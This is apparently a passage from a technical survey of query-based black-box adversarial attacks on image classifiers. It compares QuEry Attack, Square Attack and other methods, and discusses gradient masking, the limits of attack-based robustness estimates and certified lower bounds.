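QuEry Attack, the genetic algorithm of Lapid and colleagues, uses a population of 70. Like Square Attack, it starts from vertical stripes and mutates candidates with random squares of decreasing size. To choose a parent, it draws 25 candidates at random and takes the fittest. Crossover swaps one continuous run of pixels between two parents, which keeps more of each parent's spatial pattern than GenAttack's coordinate-by-coordinate swap. The fittest candidate passes unchanged into the next generation.

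The comparison with Square Attack used 200 correctly classified images per dataset, with limits of 42,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 84,000 on ImageNet. The table gives success rates and median queries for ImageNet.

| Model | L∞ limit | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 12/255 | 100%, 22 | 95.5%, 32 |
| Inception-v3 | 6/255 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 12/255 | 100%, 13 | 100%, 26 |
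| ResNet-50 | 6/255 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
| VGG-16 | 12/255 | 100%, 1 | 100%, 5 |
| VGG-16 | 6/255 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |

A median below 70 means the typical attack ended within the first generation, before any selection or crossover. The comparison at 12/255 is therefore mostly between two sets of random stripes. At 6/255 the typical attack evolves for up to about four generations, and the two methods' results are close.

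QuEry Attack has a clearer lead on CIFAR-10, but the Square Attack figures there look unreliable. On Inception-v3, Square Attack's success rate falls from 95.5% at a limit of 6/255 to 89.5% at 24/255. Any perturbation allowed at 6/255 is also allowed at 24/255, so a sound attack should do at least about as well with the larger limit. The drop suggests a fault in the Square Attack setup. Lapid and colleagues describe long struggles with other groups' code, and for a third attack, based on particle swarms, they had to reuse results for models on which they had not run it.

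The experiments also don't test QuEry Attack without crossover or with a population of one. They show that an evolutionary search with good mutations can match Square Attack on ImageNet, but not whether keeping 70 candidates works better than keeping one. A population of 70 does let the attacker send 70 queries at once, which saves time if the service accepts batches.

### A benchmark of 29 query attacks

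Zheng and colleagues reduce such set-up problems by running all the attacks in one code base. Their benchmark, BlackboxBench, covers 29 query-based attacks in targeted and untargeted settings, under L2 and L∞ limits. It uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class.

Square Attack performed best among attacks that search at random using the model's scores. MCG was the strongest score-based attack overall, in both targeted and untargeted settings. But MCG and the next strongest, PRGF, also use a surrogate, a second model that the attacker owns and can differentiate, and they use its gradients to choose which perturbations to try on the attacked model. This requires a model trained for the same task, which we don't assume the attacker has here, so we can infer little from MCG's advantage about how well a search can do with scores alone.

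Zheng and colleagues also found that the newer networks ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which they attribute to smoother decision boundaries. The choice of attacks may also contribute to the difference. Square Attack's shapes, for instance, suit the small convolutional filters of older networks, and an attack designed for a vision transformer might narrow the gap.

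### Why a failed search does not prove robustness

An attack tests the model only on the images it queries. On a CIFAR-10 image with an L∞ limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 brightness levels, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. A search with 10,000 queries tries almost none of them. An adversarial example is conclusive because anyone can check its norm and the model's prediction, but a failed search doesn't show that none exist.

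Andriushchenko and colleagues showed how far off the estimate can be by testing two models that classify MNIST's handwritten digits. The first had undergone adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made against it. That training used an L∞ limit of 0.3, but they attacked the model under an L2 limit of 2.5. The second was trained with logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large logits, and they attacked it under an L∞ limit of 0.3. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, repeatedly steps along the gradient and projects back into the permitted set. Bandits and SignHunter are score-based attacks that estimate the gradient or its signs.

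| Attack | Robust accuracy, adversarial training, L2 2.5 | Robust accuracy, logit squeezing, L∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| PGD, many restarts | 36.0% (100 restarts) | 5.0% (10,000 restarts) |
| SignHunter | 94.9% | 65.7% |
| Bandits | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| Square Attack, one run | 2.4% | 2.6% |

All of these figures are upper bounds on the same two quantities, so the lowest in each column is the most accurate. An evaluator who ran only SignHunter under L2 would have reported 94.9% robust accuracy for a model whose true robust accuracy is at most 2.4%.

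SignHunter failed under the L2 limit because it changes every pixel by the same amount. With 784 pixels, an L2 limit of 2.5 allows a change of only 2.5/28, or about 0.09, per pixel. The developers had trained this model to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, so SignHunter searched only the part of the L2 ball where the model was strongest.

### Misleading gradients

PGD's poor results come from gradient masking, in which the gradient gives little or no useful information about where the adversarial examples are. Suppose the fitness depends on a single coordinate as follows:

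> F(δ) = δ + 0.01 sin(1000δ)

The ripples never change F by more than 0.01, but they dominate its slope, which is 1 + 10 cos(1000δ). The slope is negative at about 47% of points, so a gradient attack often steps the wrong way. Comparing F at two points 0.05 apart always gives the correct direction, because F rises by at least 0.03 between them. Square Attack makes comparisons of this kind, since a square moves a value from −ε to +ε or back.

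Using only scores does not protect an attack from the ripples. A population helps against this gradient masking only if its members are far enough apart. Natural evolution strategies average F over their sample, which multiplies the height of the ripples by exp(−(1000σ)²/2), where σ is the spread of the sample. At σ = 0.001, the value used on Inception-v3, the ripples keep 61% of their height, and the estimated slope still has the wrong sign at about 45% of points. At σ = 0.003, they keep about 1%, and the estimated slope is positive everywhere.

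Some defences have no useful gradient because they process the image first. Lapid and colleagues put three such processing steps in front of the classifier: JPEG compression, reduction to eight brightness levels, and smoothing. At an L∞ limit of 6/255, QuEry Attack still succeeded on at least 93.5% of the CIFAR-10 images and 99.5% of the ImageNet images that the defended model had classified correctly.

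They also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and succeeded on 85% of images at a limit of 12/255. That limit is one and a half times the usual 8/255, so the result doesn't show that the network fails at 8/255.

An attacker with gradient access can do everything that an attacker with only scores can, so if a score-based search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack was weaker than it could have been, and the evaluator should suspect gradient masking. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence against masking, because both can miss the same examples. Noisy or altered scores can defeat a score-based search while leaving the model's gradients intact, so evaluators run both kinds of attack. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, includes the score-based Square Attack for this reason.

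### The MNIST challenge

In a public challenge, attackers target an adversarially trained MNIST classifier under an L∞ limit of 0.3, with no limit on queries. Roith and colleagues ran consensus-based optimisation on all 784 pixels, using a million queries per image over five runs. Their table also lists earlier results.

| Attack | Access | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guided local attack | Gradients | 88.0% |
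| Square Attack | Scores | 88.25% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | Scores | 88.53% |
| PGD | Gradients | 89.62% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 91.47% |

Square Attack also used a million queries, in 50 runs of 20,000. If both teams used the full test set of 10,000 images, its lead over consensus-based optimisation is 28 images.

Roith and colleagues conclude that consensus-based optimisation can beat gradient-based methods, and on this model it did beat the listed PGD result. However, the two attacks did not use equal amounts of computation, and more restarts greatly improved PGD on the two MNIST models above. The guided local attack, which uses gradients, gives the lowest robust accuracy of all, so the model's true robust accuracy is at most 88.0%. Counting an image as robust only if every one of these attacks fails on it cannot raise that bound and may lower it, because different attacks may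 fail on different images.

### Certified lower bounds

Unlike an attack, a certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within the limit for a given input. One approach bounds how fast the model's outputs can change. If the true class leads every other class by at least 3 logits, and no lead can shrink by more than 2 per unit of L2 distance, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 1.5 can change the prediction. The share of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Roith and colleagues note that training a network so that its outputs change this slowly often makes it less accurate on unaltered data. The proof assumes the fastest possible change in every direction, so many inputs without a certificate may still be robust. Suppose 60 of 100 test images are certified, and 12 others are either misclassified already or successfully attacked.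 Robust accuracy on the 100 images is then between 60% and 88%, and the other 28 images remain undecided without a stronger attack or a tighter proof.
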